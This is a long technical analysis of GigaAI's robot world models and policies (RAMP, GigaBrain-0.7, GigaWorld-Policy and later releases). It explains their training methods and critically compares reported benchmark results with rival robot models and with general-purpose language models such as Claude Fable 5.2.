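The value is the expected number of steps left, with a minus sign, and a failed attempt carries a large penalty. The policy doesn't receive this number directly. It receives a yes-or-no flag that depends on the advantage, which compares what happened over a stretch of n steps with what the world model expected at the start:

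advantage = rewards over the n steps + value afterwards − value before

Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the world model predicts that a robot needs 100 more steps to clear a table, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the stretch went better than predicted. If the robot had fumbled a cup and the model still predicted 95 steps, the advantage would be −10 − 95 + 100 = −5. The policy trains on both stretches, with the flag set to "good" for the first and "bad" for the second. When the robot is working, GigaAI always sets the flag to "good", so the policy can learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them.

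Physical Intelligence had introduced such a flag three months earlier, in a method called RECAP. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a separate value network and added the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. They counted every human correction as positive. The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso on a commercial machine and assembling packaging boxes, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. On the varied laundry and espresso tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one run the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

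RAMP adds the predicted scene to the flag. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes RECAP a special case of RAMP, because a RECAP policy averages over all the futures that a RAMP policy could receive:

p_RECAP(action | observation, flag) = ∫ p_RAMP(action | observation, future, flag) · p(future | observation, flag) d(future)

They add that knowing the future can only reduce the uncertainty about which action to take. Both statements are correct, but they would hold for any extra input, even a useless one. The world model uses the same camera images as the policy, so it adds no information about the scene. It can contribute what it learned from video, but only an experiment can show whether that helps.

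In one of two experiments, Wang and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations alone, with and without the world model's predictions, to clear a table, fold laundry, prepare paper towels and pack boxes. The policies with predictions did better on all four tasks. The gap was widest, about 30 percentage points, for box packing by a policy trained on all four tasks together.

The other experiment included practice on the robot. It compared RAMP with three baselines on box packing, espresso and laundry folding:

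- GigaBrain-0.5, the underlying VLA, without any practice;
- the same VLA with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the robot's better attempts more strongly than its worse ones;
- the same VLA with GigaAI's own version of RECAP, which is RAMP without the predicted scene.

RAMP had a nearly perfect success rate on all three tasks, and beat RECAP by about 30 percentage points on box packing and espresso. All the methods used the same VLA, so the comparison is a good test of what the predicted scene adds. The results aren't evidence that GigaAI's robots make espresso more reliably than Physical Intelligence's, because the two companies used different robots and success criteria. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many attempts each success rate is based on. A rise from 65% to 95% could plausibly be due to chance if each method had 10 attempts, but probably not if each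 had 20.

A further test weakens the case that the flag itself needs a world model. Wang and colleagues estimated the value of about a million video frames in three ways:

| Source of the value estimate | Average error (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Model of images and text, similar to RECAP's | 0.068 | 0.32 s |
| World model that predicts only the value | 0.084 | 0.11 s |
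| World model that predicts the scene and the value | 0.062 | 0.25 s |

Predicting the scene made the world model clearly better at estimating progress, but its lead over the image-and-text model was small. Given two frames, both models would have picked the one closer to completion about 90% of the time.

During training, GigaAI hides the world model's output from the policy 20% of the time, so that developers can switch the world model off when they need more speed. Wang and colleagues do not report separate success rates with the world model on and off, so it is unclear whether the robot needs the predictions during a task or benefits mainly from having trained with them.

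### The three systems of GigaBrain-0.7

GigaBrain-0.7, from August 2026, keeps the separate world model and adds a planner. Ye and colleagues divide it into three systems:

- **System 1** handles action. It consists of a 3-billion-parameter model of images and text and a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs the motor commands.
- **System 2** handles planning. Another model of images and text breaks the instruction into steps, so "hang the item on the hanger" might become "pick up the red hat".
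- **System 3** handles prediction and evaluation. It is a 5-billion-parameter world model based on *GigaWorld-1*, GigaAI's model for evaluating policies.

System 3 generates a short video of the current step and passes its last frame to System 1 as a picture of the goal. It also estimates progress, which GigaAI again turns into a flag:

flag = 1 if the progress estimate rises over the stretch, otherwise 0

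If the instruction is to move a cup to the left, System 3 might supply a picture of the cup further left, and System 1 would then output the push. System 3 receives the step in words, not the motor commands System 1 is about to send. Its picture therefore shows where the cup should end up, but can't show whether a particular push is too high.

Ye and colleagues write that GigaBrain-0.7's policy is conditioned on positive progress, "without explicit candidate-action scoring or selection". It does not propose several pushes, predict the result of each and carry out the best, though that would be an obvious way to use a world model. Instead, the flag stays at 1 while the robot works, and the policy outputs a single sequence of actions like those that came with progress in training. The estimate of progress is therefore used before the robot is deployed. After that, the robot should need System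 3 only for the picture.

GigaAI keeps System 3 fixed while it trains the other two systems on a particular task. It leaves out the picture in half of the training examples and the flag in 15%, which keeps System 1 from depending on either.

### Flow matching

The action expert produces motor commands by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into an action in small steps. For each training example, the method mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise ε:

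x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the finished action. The network v receives the mixture, τ and the context c, which includes the camera images and the instruction. It has to output the direction from the noise to the action, which is a − ε. The loss is the average squared error:

L = E ‖v(x, c, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

For example, suppose an action is a single number, the distance in centimetres that a gripper moves to the right. If the demonstrated action is 4, the noise is 1 and τ is 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The correct output is 4 − 1 = 3. If the network outputs 2.6, the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, and training adjusts the network to reduce the error.

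When the robot is operating, the network has no demonstrated action, so it starts with a random number and uses its own outputs to adjust it in five steps. If the number starts at 1 and the network outputs 3 each time, each step adds one-fifth of that output, and the number goes to 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 3.4 and finally 4. A real action has a number for every joint at each of dozens of moments, and the network adjusts all of them at once.

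Predicting the action directly would be simpler, but it fails when several different actions would work. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass a bottle 4 cm to the right (+4) and half pass it 4 cm to the left (−4). A network trained to minimise its squared error on the action will output the average, 0, and hit the bottle. With flow matching, a positive random number leads to an action near +4 and a negative one to an action near −4.

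### Soft Knowledge Insulation

System 1 starts from a model that already recognises objects and understands instructions. Training it on robot actions can damage this knowledge, because the errors of the new action expert also change the older network. An existing method, Knowledge Insulation, blocks those changes completely. GigaAI's version, Soft Knowledge Insulation, only reduces them. It multiplies them by a factor α between 0 and 1:

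change to the image-and-text model = change from text prediction + α × change from the action expert

Suppose that text prediction would change one weight in the network by +0.2 and the action expert would change it by −1.0. With no insulation, the weight changes by −0.8, which makes the model worse at text. With full insulation, it changes by +0.2, and the action expert has no influence. With α = 0.1, the action expert's contribution shrinks to −0.1, so the weight changes by +0.1, a smaller change but still in the direction that improves text prediction. Even with full insulation, the image-and-text model can learn from robot actions, because its text training includes actions written as tokens.

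The compromise is plausible, but Ye and colleagues do not report the value of α or compare the method with full insulation. They did test how closely to connect the action expert to the image-and-text model. With the closest connection, which links the two at every layer, the robot folded shirts in 30% of attempts and took 0.22 seconds per decision. With a looser connection, it took 0.07 seconds per decision but never folded a shirt.

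### What more data did

GigaAI trained Systems 1 and 2 on 37,257 hours of recordings and 272 million image-and-text examples. The real-robot recordings cover 16 types of robot, but GigaAI's own Maker H01 and M01 supplied 64% of the frames, and eight other types supplied less than 1% each.

Ye and colleagues trained the same model on larger and larger parts of the data. More data always reduced the error on held-out recordings. On real robots, fruit picking improved gradually with more robot data, while the success rate for folding crumpled clothes rose much more steeply. The researchers interpret the steep rise as "capability emergence with scale".

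Steady improvement in each action could also look like a sudden new ability, because folding clothes takes many actions in a row and a single mistake can ruin the attempt. If a fold takes ten actions that each succeed 80% of the time, the whole fold succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Raising each action's success rate to 95% raises the total to about 60%. Either way, the data is useful to GigaAI, but the scaling studies cover training done before System 3 is connected, so they support collecting more data, not using a world model to guide the robot.

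### Removing System 3

The paper's most informative test removed System 3's outputs one at a time. It used three tasks: folding clothes and wrapping gifts on two versions of AgileX's PiPER arms, and sorting cubes on the Maker H01 humanoid.

| | Without System 3 | Picture only | Progress flag only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes, success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Folding clothes, average time | 107 s | 83 s | 79 s | 75 s |
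| Wrapping gifts, success | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Sorting cubes, success | 40% | 50% | 45% | 55% |

Ye and colleagues typically ran 10 to 20 attempts per test. Even with 10 attempts, the jump from 0% to 80% in gift wrapping is too large to be chance. The 15-point gain in cube sorting could easily be chance, although the average score for partial completion also rose, from 55% to 87.5%. System 3 made the robot faster at folding clothes, which it could already do.

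For gift wrapping, the flag seems to have mattered more than the picture. This complicates the case for the world model, because RECAP produces a similar flag without one, and the earlier test of value estimates found little difference in accuracy. The picture's effect is a fairer measure of what scene prediction contributes. It raised the success rate for gift wrapping from 0% to 20% by itself and from 60% to 80% when added to the flag. Those gains would still be valuable if they held up over more attempts.

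Research outside GigaAI also supports using a world model's predictions. *World Pilot* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) connected a VLA called ABot-M0 to Cosmos Policy, a WAM built on Nvidia's video models, and kept the WAM fixed. In a simulator with 10,030 altered versions of familiar tasks, the VLA's success rate rose from 80.5% to 84.7%. With a world model that predicts only scenes in place of the WAM, the rate was 82.6%.

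Their results on real robots were more striking. After training on one set of towels, the VLA alone folded an unfamiliar towel in 5% of 20 attempts, and the version with predictions did so in 70%. On familiar towels, the rates were 50% and 85%. If predictions generally help more in unfamiliar conditions, GigaAI's test may understate the value of System 3, because Ye and colleagues did not repeat that test with unfamiliar objects or surroundings.

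Lin and colleagues also found that passing on the world model's internal numbers worked slightly better than passing on a picture (84.7% versus 83.5%). They suggest that a picture includes irrelevant detail such as texture and lighting. RAMP used internal numbers, but GigaBrain-0.7 uses a picture. Both take time to compute, and Lin and colleagues warn that running a second model at every decision makes their method less suited to fast reactions. The GigaBrain-0.7 paper gives no running time for System 3.

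### GigaBrain-0.7 against π0.5

GigaAI compares its model with one main outside model, π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence published in 2025. Ye and colleagues trained both models further on demonstrations of each task and ran them on the same robots. The table gives their average success rates.

| | π0.5 | GigaBrain-0.7 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, PiPER arms | 88.8% | 91.5% | 2.7 points |
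| Following instructions, Maker H01 | 75.2% | 84.2% | 9.0 points |
| Complex tasks, PiPER arms | 76.6% | 84.9% | 8.3 points |
| Complex tasks, Maker H01 | 45.2% | 74.1% | 28.9 points |

GigaBrain-0.7 led in all four groups, but by much more on GigaAI's own humanoid, the Maker H01. That robot supplied 44% of the real-robot frames in GigaBrain-0.7's general training, whereas π0.5 could learn how it moves only from the demonstrations for each task. Customers who buy a Maker robot would benefit from that extra training, so the larger lead is the relevant one for them. The PiPER results are a better guide to the quality of the models. On PiPER, the two models tied at sorting cubes and storing household items, and GigaBrain-0.7's lead came mostly from arranging tableware and sweeping up rice.

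The comparison also can't isolate the world model's effect, because the two policies differ in data, size and design. By August 2026 π0.5 was more than a year old, though GigaAI may not have had a newer option, since Physical Intelligence did not open its latest models to outside developers until October.

Practice on real robots produced some of the largest gains in the paper. Ye and colleagues tested four tasks: packing a gift box, installing a bearing, inserting a mechanical link, and threading and tightening a cable tie. The average success rate was 30% after training on demonstrations alone. Training on recorded attempts raised it to 57.5%, and further practice with human corrections raised it to 100% on every task. Even a robot that succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate of about 86%, but the improvement is too large to doubt. Its source is less clear, because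 Ye and colleagues did not test simply adding the human corrections to the demonstrations, which would take fewer resources.

### GigaWorld-Policy: predicting video only in training

*GigaWorld-Policy* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in ordinary policy training. At each moment, a demonstration gives the policy only a few hundred numbers to imitate, which are the joint movements for the next 48 steps. Many different scenes call for similar movements, so the policy can learn a few stock motions and ignore much of what the cameras show. A video of what happened next contains far more information, and to predict it, the network has to represent how the movement affects the objects.

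GigaWorld-Policy therefore learns both. It starts from Wan 2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters, and trains on about 10,000 hours of video of robots and of people at work. It then trains on 50 demonstrations of each task with a combined loss:

L = 5 × L_action + 1 × L_video

Both parts use flow matching. For every 48 steps of action, the network also predicts four future images, one every 12 steps.

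Other WAMs had done this, but many also generate the video while the robot is working, which is slow because a video takes far more computation than a list of joint movements. GigaWorld-Policy avoids this by designing the network so that the part that predicts the images can use the action, but the part that produces the action cannot use the predicted images. In the cup example, the network must predict a tipped cup during training if the push was high, and its errors in that prediction also correct how it represents the push. After training, GigaAI can leave out the images without changing the action.

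Ye and colleagues measured the time per decision on an Nvidia A100 and the success rate on real PiPER arms. The four tasks were clearing a desk, scanning a QR code, sweeping up rubbish and stacking bowls. Motus and Cosmos Policy are WAMs from other groups.

| Policy | Type | Time per decision | Average score on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy | WAM | 0.36 s | 83% |
| Motus | WAM | 3.23 s | 76% |
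| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 1.41 s | 58% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 0.23 s | 69% |
| GigaBrain-0 | VLA | 0.45 s | 68% |

GigaWorld-Policy was nine times as fast as Motus, and its success rate was 7 points higher. The speed result is more reliable, because the difference in success is within the margin of error for 80 attempts per policy. The scoring was also lenient, since the robot could try up to five times within each attempt and earn half a point for picking up an object without placing it correctly.

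In simulation, Motus was slightly ahead, with 88% against 86% across 50 tasks. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal on real robots to speed, since a slow policy acts on outdated images and corrects its mistakes late. Their explanation fits the simulation result, because a simulator normally waits for the policy to finish computing, so the images don't become outdated.

The project page for GigaAI's *GigaWorld-Policy* advertises a tenfold speed-up and a 35% higher success rate. The paper supports a ninefold speed-up, and its real-robot results don't show a 35% improvement over any of the four baselines, in either percentage points or relative terms.

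GigaAI's best evidence that learning to predict helps a robot act comes from experiments that remove parts of GigaWorld-Policy. The success rate was 60% in the paper's table, or 65% in its text, when task training included no future images, 76% with one future image, and 83% with four. The network and the demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain of about 20 points must come from the added prediction.

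Earlier training on video mattered even more. A network trained from scratch had a 45% success rate. Starting from the video generator raised this to 57%, and adding training on the robot and human video raised it to 83%. After this training, GigaWorld-Policy needed only five demonstrations per task to match what π0.5 achieved with 50. Needing fewer demonstrations may matter more than a slightly higher success rate to a company that has to teach robots new jobs at each customer's site.

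The benefit may not depend on predicting the future. Training the network to reconstruct the current image, or to estimate the distance to each object, would also force it to process the whole scene. Ye and colleagues did not test these alternatives, so their experiment shows that a richer training signal helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from predicting change.

### The faster version

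In July 2026, GigaAI published a successor, *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It splits the network into a large part for images and a much smaller part for actions, so that only the smaller part has to refine the action repeatedly. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, the time per decision fell from 293 to 110 milliseconds. Rewriting the software in C++ reduced it to 85 milliseconds.

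Ye and colleagues describe this as 23% faster than π0.5, which took 110 milliseconds on the same card, but they report a C++ figure only for their own model. Before the C++ step, the two models were equally fast. Matching a VLA's speed is still a considerable achievement for a WAM, given that Motus took more than three seconds on an A100.

The new version scored 85% at picking up fruit, compared with 80% for the first GigaWorld-Policy and 76% for π0.5. An automated research program had tuned the new version's training settings on the same task, and the paper describes no similar tuning for the other models. On two longer tasks, heating food and arranging tableware, the new version succeeded in 80% of attempts, while π0.5 and the first GigaWorld-Policy both succeeded in 60%. With only 20 attempts per model, both the new version's lead and the tie between the other two could be chance, but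 the first version's advantage over π0.5 did not appear in every test.

### Comparisons GigaAI has not made

The first GigaWorld-Policy beat GigaBrain-0, a VLA from 2025, but GigaAI has not reported testing either version of GigaWorld-Policy against GigaBrain-0.7 on the same tasks. Customers and investors therefore can't tell whether a robot does better with a separate world model that keeps running after training or with one used only during training. GigaWorld-Policy would be cheaper to run, which is a reason to prefer it if the success rates are similar.

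GigaAI's own staff designed the real-robot tasks described here, trained the competing policies and judged the results. Most of the tasks involve moving, folding or sorting things on a table. They require skill, but few test how the robot handles a property that a camera can't measure, such as the friction under a cup. Ye and colleagues do not report how often System 3's pictures of the goal were wrong, or what System 1 did when they were.

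GigaAI also has not reported a comparison, at equal cost, between adding a world model and adding demonstrations. At the Chinese prices for teleoperated data, 100 more hours of gift wrapping would cost 50,000 to 100,000 yuan. The robot takes about a minute to wrap a gift, so those hours would yield roughly 6,000 more examples. The policy without System 3 failed every time at this task, and no amount of imitation may be enough to fix that.

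## How well GigaAI's models perform

A world model can be judged by whether its videos look real, whether its predictions are accurate, and whether robots that use it finish their tasks. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, if a cup stays upright in seven of ten similar pushes, a model that generates ten lifelike videos of the cup sliding upright has failed to predict the three falls.

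The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, captures that mistake. For each push, it takes the squared gap between the probability the model gave and what happened, counting 1 if the cup stayed upright and 0 if it fell:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the cup stays upright 70% of the time, a model that always gives this outcome a probability of 1 averages 0.3 × 1² = 0.3. A model that gives it a probability of 0.7 averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone watching one video at a time can't see this difference, because every video shows something that could happen. A robot can also finish tasks without accurate predictions. For example, one that always pushes cups near the base will rarely spill one, whatever its world model predicts.

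### Levels, criteria and the REAL tests

GigaAI's five-level scale places lifelike video at level 1, useful robot actions at level 2, and predicting the physical effects of an action at level 4. This order implies that robots can become useful before world models can predict those effects correctly. That fits the design of GigaWorld-Policy, which can skip its video predictions once training ends.

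In October 2026, Huang said the field had made no breakthrough at level 2. He also told Yicai Global that world models were generally three to four years behind language models. That seems to understate the gap, since ChatGPT was already reaching a mass market three to four years earlier, and no robot policy had done anything similar by October.

Baidu, the Chinese search company that also runs robotaxis, proposed different criteria on 3 November, when it presented its driving world model, Apollo World. As 钛媒体 explains, two of them are minimum requirements:

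- **Causality:** the model predicts the next moment from the current one, and doesn't piece images together backwards.
- **Interactivity:** an action from outside changes what happens next. If the driverless car slows down, the simulated pedestrians have to react.

The other three measure how useful the model is:

- **Physical accuracy:** skills learned in the virtual world still work in the real one.
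- **Persistence:** objects and details do not drift when the model runs for a long time.
- **Speed:** computing time does not grow as the scene becomes more complex.

None of the criteria on Baidu's list measures how attractive the video looks. GigaAI's methods would get mixed results on them. Changing the colours in recorded footage fails on interactivity, because the arm's movement is fixed in advance. GigaWorld-0's base model should pass that test, because it generates different futures for different instructions, but its 61-frame clips are too short to reveal much about persistence. Baidu's list has no agreed pass mark, and 钛媒体 points out that only Baidu's own data supports the claim that Apollo World meets the criteria.

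A test by an outside body would be more useful. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published one, called REAL, on 24 November. It uses 158 measures across five areas of ability. Kling 4.0, a closed model, ranked first among the 16 world models with 53.32 points. Closed models averaged 48.7 points and open models 30.3. 钛媒体 names only the top model, so it is unclear whether any GigaAI model was among the 16.

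If GigaAI was included, its entry was most likely GigaWorld-1, which would belong to the weaker open group. GigaAI and Tsinghua University released the model, its data and a benchmark in July, according to Securities Times (证券时报). GigaWorld-1 needs accurate predictions more than most of GigaAI's models do, because it is meant for evaluating robot policies and has to show the robot failing when the real one would.

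### What RoboDojo asks of a robot

The best outside evidence on whether GigaAI's policies finish tasks comes from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and elsewhere. It has 42 tasks for a pair of simulated robot arms and 18 for real ones. A non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard, and companies may not fund or operate the official evaluation.

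The simulated tasks fall into five groups:

- **Generalisation** (12 tasks) repeats ordinary tasks in changed surroundings. Half of the attempts use new backgrounds, lighting and objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table.
- **Precision** (8 tasks) includes pushing tubes into narrow holes.
- **Long-horizon** (8 tasks) requires several steps in order, such as sorting a group of objects and sometimes passing one from arm to arm.
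- **Memory** (6 tasks) depends on something no longer in view. In one task, an object disappears along a conveyor belt and the robot has to pick out a matching one later.
- **Open** (8 tasks) uses goals absent from the training data, although the skills they need appear there.

A policy attempts each task 50 times, for 2,100 attempts in total. The success rate counts only finished tasks, while the score also gives credit for partial progress. A robot that sorts most of the objects but misplaces the last one earns part of the score but counts as a failure. The overall result is the average of the five groups, so each memory task carries twice the weight of a generalisation task.

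The organisers supply 3,500 simulated demonstrations totalling almost 21 hours, with 100 for each of 34 tasks and another 100 recorded in cluttered scenes. Developers can start from a pretrained model, and many did. For comparison, three people operated the simulated arms through virtual-reality equipment. Each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped to build the training set, so their results represent expert performance.

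Chen and colleagues trained and tested 30 policies, including the first GigaWorld-Policy. The table gives success rates as of 3 July 2026, with the best policy in each row.

| | GigaWorld-Policy | Best policy | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 2.89% | 9.33% | 87.83% |
| Precision | 1.83% | 12.00% | 64.00% |
| Long-horizon | 8.92% | 14.92% | 74.25% |
| Memory | 2.22% | 12.11% | 74.33% |
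| Open | 0.50% | 1.67% | 79.75% |
| Overall | 3.27% | 8.80% | 76.03% |

GigaWorld-Policy came eighth by score, with 6.20. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came third, with 11.41, and its success rate of 6.91% was more than double GigaWorld-Policy's. But in GigaAI's own tests on real robot arms, GigaWorld-Policy had beaten π0.5 by 83% to 69%.

The two tests differ in many ways. RoboDojo's result comes from a simulator, and its researchers may not have tuned GigaWorld-Policy as well as GigaAI would have. Likewise, GigaAI may have got worse results from π0.5 than Physical Intelligence would have. The reversal is a good reason not to rely on either company's comparison with a rival.

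GigaWorld-Policy also performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. Its generalisation score was 10.28 in the standard setting and 0.41 in the randomised one, a drop of 96%. The score for π0.5 dropped by 72%, from 20.92 to 5.82. Nearly every policy lost most of its score, but GigaWorld-Policy lost more than most of the leading policies. Learning to predict video did not make it as robust as supporters of world models hope.

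RoboDojo's real-robot results don't include a GigaAI model, but they show how much the choice of tasks matters. On six tasks with PiPER arms, π0.5 had a success rate of 21.7%. In GigaAI's tests of GigaBrain-0.7, also on PiPER arms, π0.5 averaged between 77% and 89%. Both groups had trained π0.5 further on demonstrations of each task. GigaAI's tasks were evidently much easier, so GigaBrain-0.7's success rates of 85% to 92% on them aren't a general measure of its reliability.

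### The models of 8 December

GigaAI released two models on 8 December 2026, both of which Securities Times describes as world-action models (WAMs). One is GigaBrain-0.8-WAM, the successor to GigaBrain-0.7, which was a vision-language-action model (VLA). So GigaAI seems to have moved its main line of models to the design it developed in GigaWorld-Policy.

JRJ reports that GigaBrain-0.8-WAM took first place in RoboDojo's overall table with a score of 44.05 and a success rate of 38.09%. JRJ does not say whether these results came from simulation or real robots, but the success rate suggests simulation. RoboDojo's real-robot test consists of 180 attempts, and no whole number of successes would give 38.09%, since 68 would give 37.8% and 69 would give 38.3%.

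If so, GigaBrain-0.8-WAM succeeded more than four times as often as July's best policy and half as often as the human experts. Chance is unlikely to explain a jump that large, because with 2,100 attempts a result near 38% would normally vary by only about two points either way.

Its failures were probably not near misses. Assuming that a finished task earns 100 points, the successes account for 38.09 of the 44.05 points. The other 5.96 came from the 61.91% of attempts that failed, so a failed attempt earned on average

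5.96 / 0.6191 ≈ 9.6 points

The robot usually failed early in the task or never started it. A customer might prefer that to a robot that ruins the last step, but a person would then have to do most of the task.

JRJ doesn't name the runner-up or give results for the five groups, so it's unknown whether GigaBrain-0.8-WAM improved at unfamiliar scenes and new instructions, where July's policies were weakest, or mainly at tasks with demonstrations.

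The other release, GigaWorld-Policy-0.6, controls multi-fingered robot hands. JRJ reports that it ranked first in two tests of such hands, Bench2Dex and HandsOn Core-50, but gives no scores. A first place is weak evidence without a score or a list of competitors, particularly because first places are so common in this field. 钛媒体 counts 12 for the carmaker Xpeng's WorldGPT in November alone. That month, Huawei Cloud's CloudRobo-WM1.2 also led two other robot benchmarks, with average success rates of 88.98% and 81.73%.

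Those percentages are far higher than GigaBrain's 38.09%, but they come from different tasks and don't show that Huawei's model is better. According to a report that 钛媒体 cites, Huawei's model can also predict whether a pushed cup will slide or tip over. The two benchmarks measure how often a robot finishes a task, so they don't test that claim.

### Did Claude Fable 5.2 do better?

A month before GigaAI's release, Anthropic had reported a much higher score for a general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5.2, which it launched on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". The results table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model at 64.9% on "RoboDojo Sim", compared with 27.6% for the previous version, 39.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

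GigaAI could still be first in RoboDojo's table, because Anthropic ran its test internally. Under the July rules, a verified entry has to go through RoboDojo's online system and pass a check on hidden layouts, and the developer has to release the trained model and its code. Anthropic does not release its models' weights, so Fable 5.2 could not qualify. JRJ does not say whether GigaAI's entry is verified. If it is, other researchers should be able to download the model and repeat the test.

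The two results are not directly comparable on the published information:

| | GigaBrain-0.8-WAM | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | Score 44.05, success rate 38.09% | 64.9%, not labelled as either |
| Where it appears | RoboDojo's overall table | Anthropic's own table |
| Tasks | Not listed, apparently the simulated ones | "RoboDojo Sim", not listed |
| Training on RoboDojo's demonstrations | Not stated | Not stated |
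| Tools available during the test | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's product page refers readers to the model's system card, a technical report, for the methods. 钛媒体 calls the 64.9% a success rate and describes a simulation with two arms, which matches RoboDojo's set-up. But a general-purpose model could have had, for example, software for planning arm movements or unlimited time to think while the simulator waited. Either would help it in ways that might not carry over to a working robot.

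Even so, Fable 5.2 is probably the stronger of the two in simulation. Its lead is 21 points if the 64.9% is a score and 27 points if it is a success rate. Its grasp of language should help most with the open tasks, but those make up only a fifth of the overall result. If Anthropic used the same five groups and Fable 5.2 had been perfect at the open tasks, it would still have needed an average of

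(5 × 64.9 − 100) / 4 ≈ 56

on the other four, which include precision and memory. If the results are comparable, GigaBrain-0.8-WAM would rank close to Opus 5.5 and above GPT-6 Astra, but well below the newest Claude model.

### GR00T 2 and the contest among robot models

Nvidia released its own world-action model, GR00T 2, on the same day that Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. It has about 2 billion parameters and, like GigaWorld-Policy, starts from a video generator. Nvidia's tests concentrated on skills the robot had never practised. 钛媒体 reports these success rates:

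| Task | What the model had seen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placing filter paper with a two-armed robot | Video of people doing chemistry experiments | 65% |
| Assembling a toy truck, up to four minutes | People demonstrating with a hand-held gripper | 60% |
| 50 unpractised tasks | No robot demonstrations of them | 40% on average |
| The same 50 tasks | Five demonstrations of each | 95% on average |

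The last two rows are the most relevant to GigaAI. Its paper on the first GigaWorld-Policy reported that five demonstrations were enough to match what π0.5 achieved with 50. A customer with a new job for a robot wants it to learn from few demonstrations, and Nvidia reports this ability on far more tasks. However, GR00T 2's 95% isn't comparable with GigaBrain's 38.09%, because Nvidia chose its own tasks. GR00T-N1.7, an older model in the series, scored only 1.31% in RoboDojo's July simulation tests.

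Nvidia has already released 100,000 hours of human video and planned to publish the model's code in December. Robot makers could then adapt a free model of this quality instead of paying for a GigaBrain licence. GigaAI's speed advantage is also shrinking. Galaxea's G0.7, which appeared on 24 November, likewise predicts video only during training, and it generates an action in 60 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. GigaWorld-Policy-0.5 took 85 milliseconds on the older RTX 4090, so the two may be about equally fast on the same hardware.

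### The case that robots won't need their own models

General-purpose models such as Claude or GPT may be a larger threat to GigaAI than rival robot makers. If they can control a robot well enough, customers might not need a specialist model from GigaAI or Nvidia.

The evaluation company Playground has published the strongest data for this view. It combines many benchmarks into an index in which a rating lead translates into odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

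odds = 10^(rating lead / 400)

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about 800 points above π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so Astra's odds of beating π0 are roughly 100 to 1. As of 23 November, language models held the first two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The leading model's odds of beating π0 had doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks since September. Dedicated robot models were still improving at the slower rate.

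The language-model companies can also spread the cost of a model over coding, office work and research, whereas GigaAI has to recover it from robots. 钛媒体 reports that OpenAI closed its separate robotics team in November and moved the researchers into its core research group. The move suggests that OpenAI expects progress in robotics to come from its main models.

But most of the acceleration in the five-week trend comes from two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released eight days apart. Together they added 281 rating points, enough to multiply the odds by about five. Two releases are too few to establish that the pace will last. Playground also sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in them.

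Playground's explanation also weakens the argument. A language model usually controls a robot by writing code, so its robot rating should follow its coding ability, and across 21 models it mostly does. But GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2 is 190 points higher. Playground believes the laboratories trained their newest models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this. If so, the models' success shows that large companies can build good robot models when they try, not that robot training is unnecessary.

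Success on real robots is also still rare and expensive. On RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, the best language model completes only a tenth of the hardest tasks, according to Playground. Each success takes, on average, ten attempts, which together last about half an hour and cost $115 in computing charges. Playground projects that the completion rate will reach nine in ten within a year if the recent trend continues. On the two-year trend, it would reach only about a quarter, which is too low to be useful in a factory or a home.

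### Slow planning and fast control

Speed is the clearest reason to keep a specialist model. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested earlier language models on simulated arms and legged robots for Anthropic. They estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced requires a command about every 12 milliseconds. The language models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. To measure ability apart from speed, the researchers paused the simulator while the models generated commands, which isn't possible with a real robot.

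A fixed arm tolerates delays better, because it can usually stop and wait without falling over. A slow model can therefore sort objects on a table, though it would struggle with a cup that has started to tip. In the same tests, the best language model finished only 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it controlled an arm directly. Fable 5.2's later result suggests that direct control has improved greatly, but a better plan doesn't help if the next command arrives too late.

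Many developers therefore use a large model to read the instruction and choose the next step, and a smaller one to control the joints. Google DeepMind did this in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5. In trials at two Mercedes-Benz factories, one model tracked the workflow while another moved a humanoid's arms and hands, and the robot sorted parts with a 96% success rate. Google did not disclose the number of attempts.

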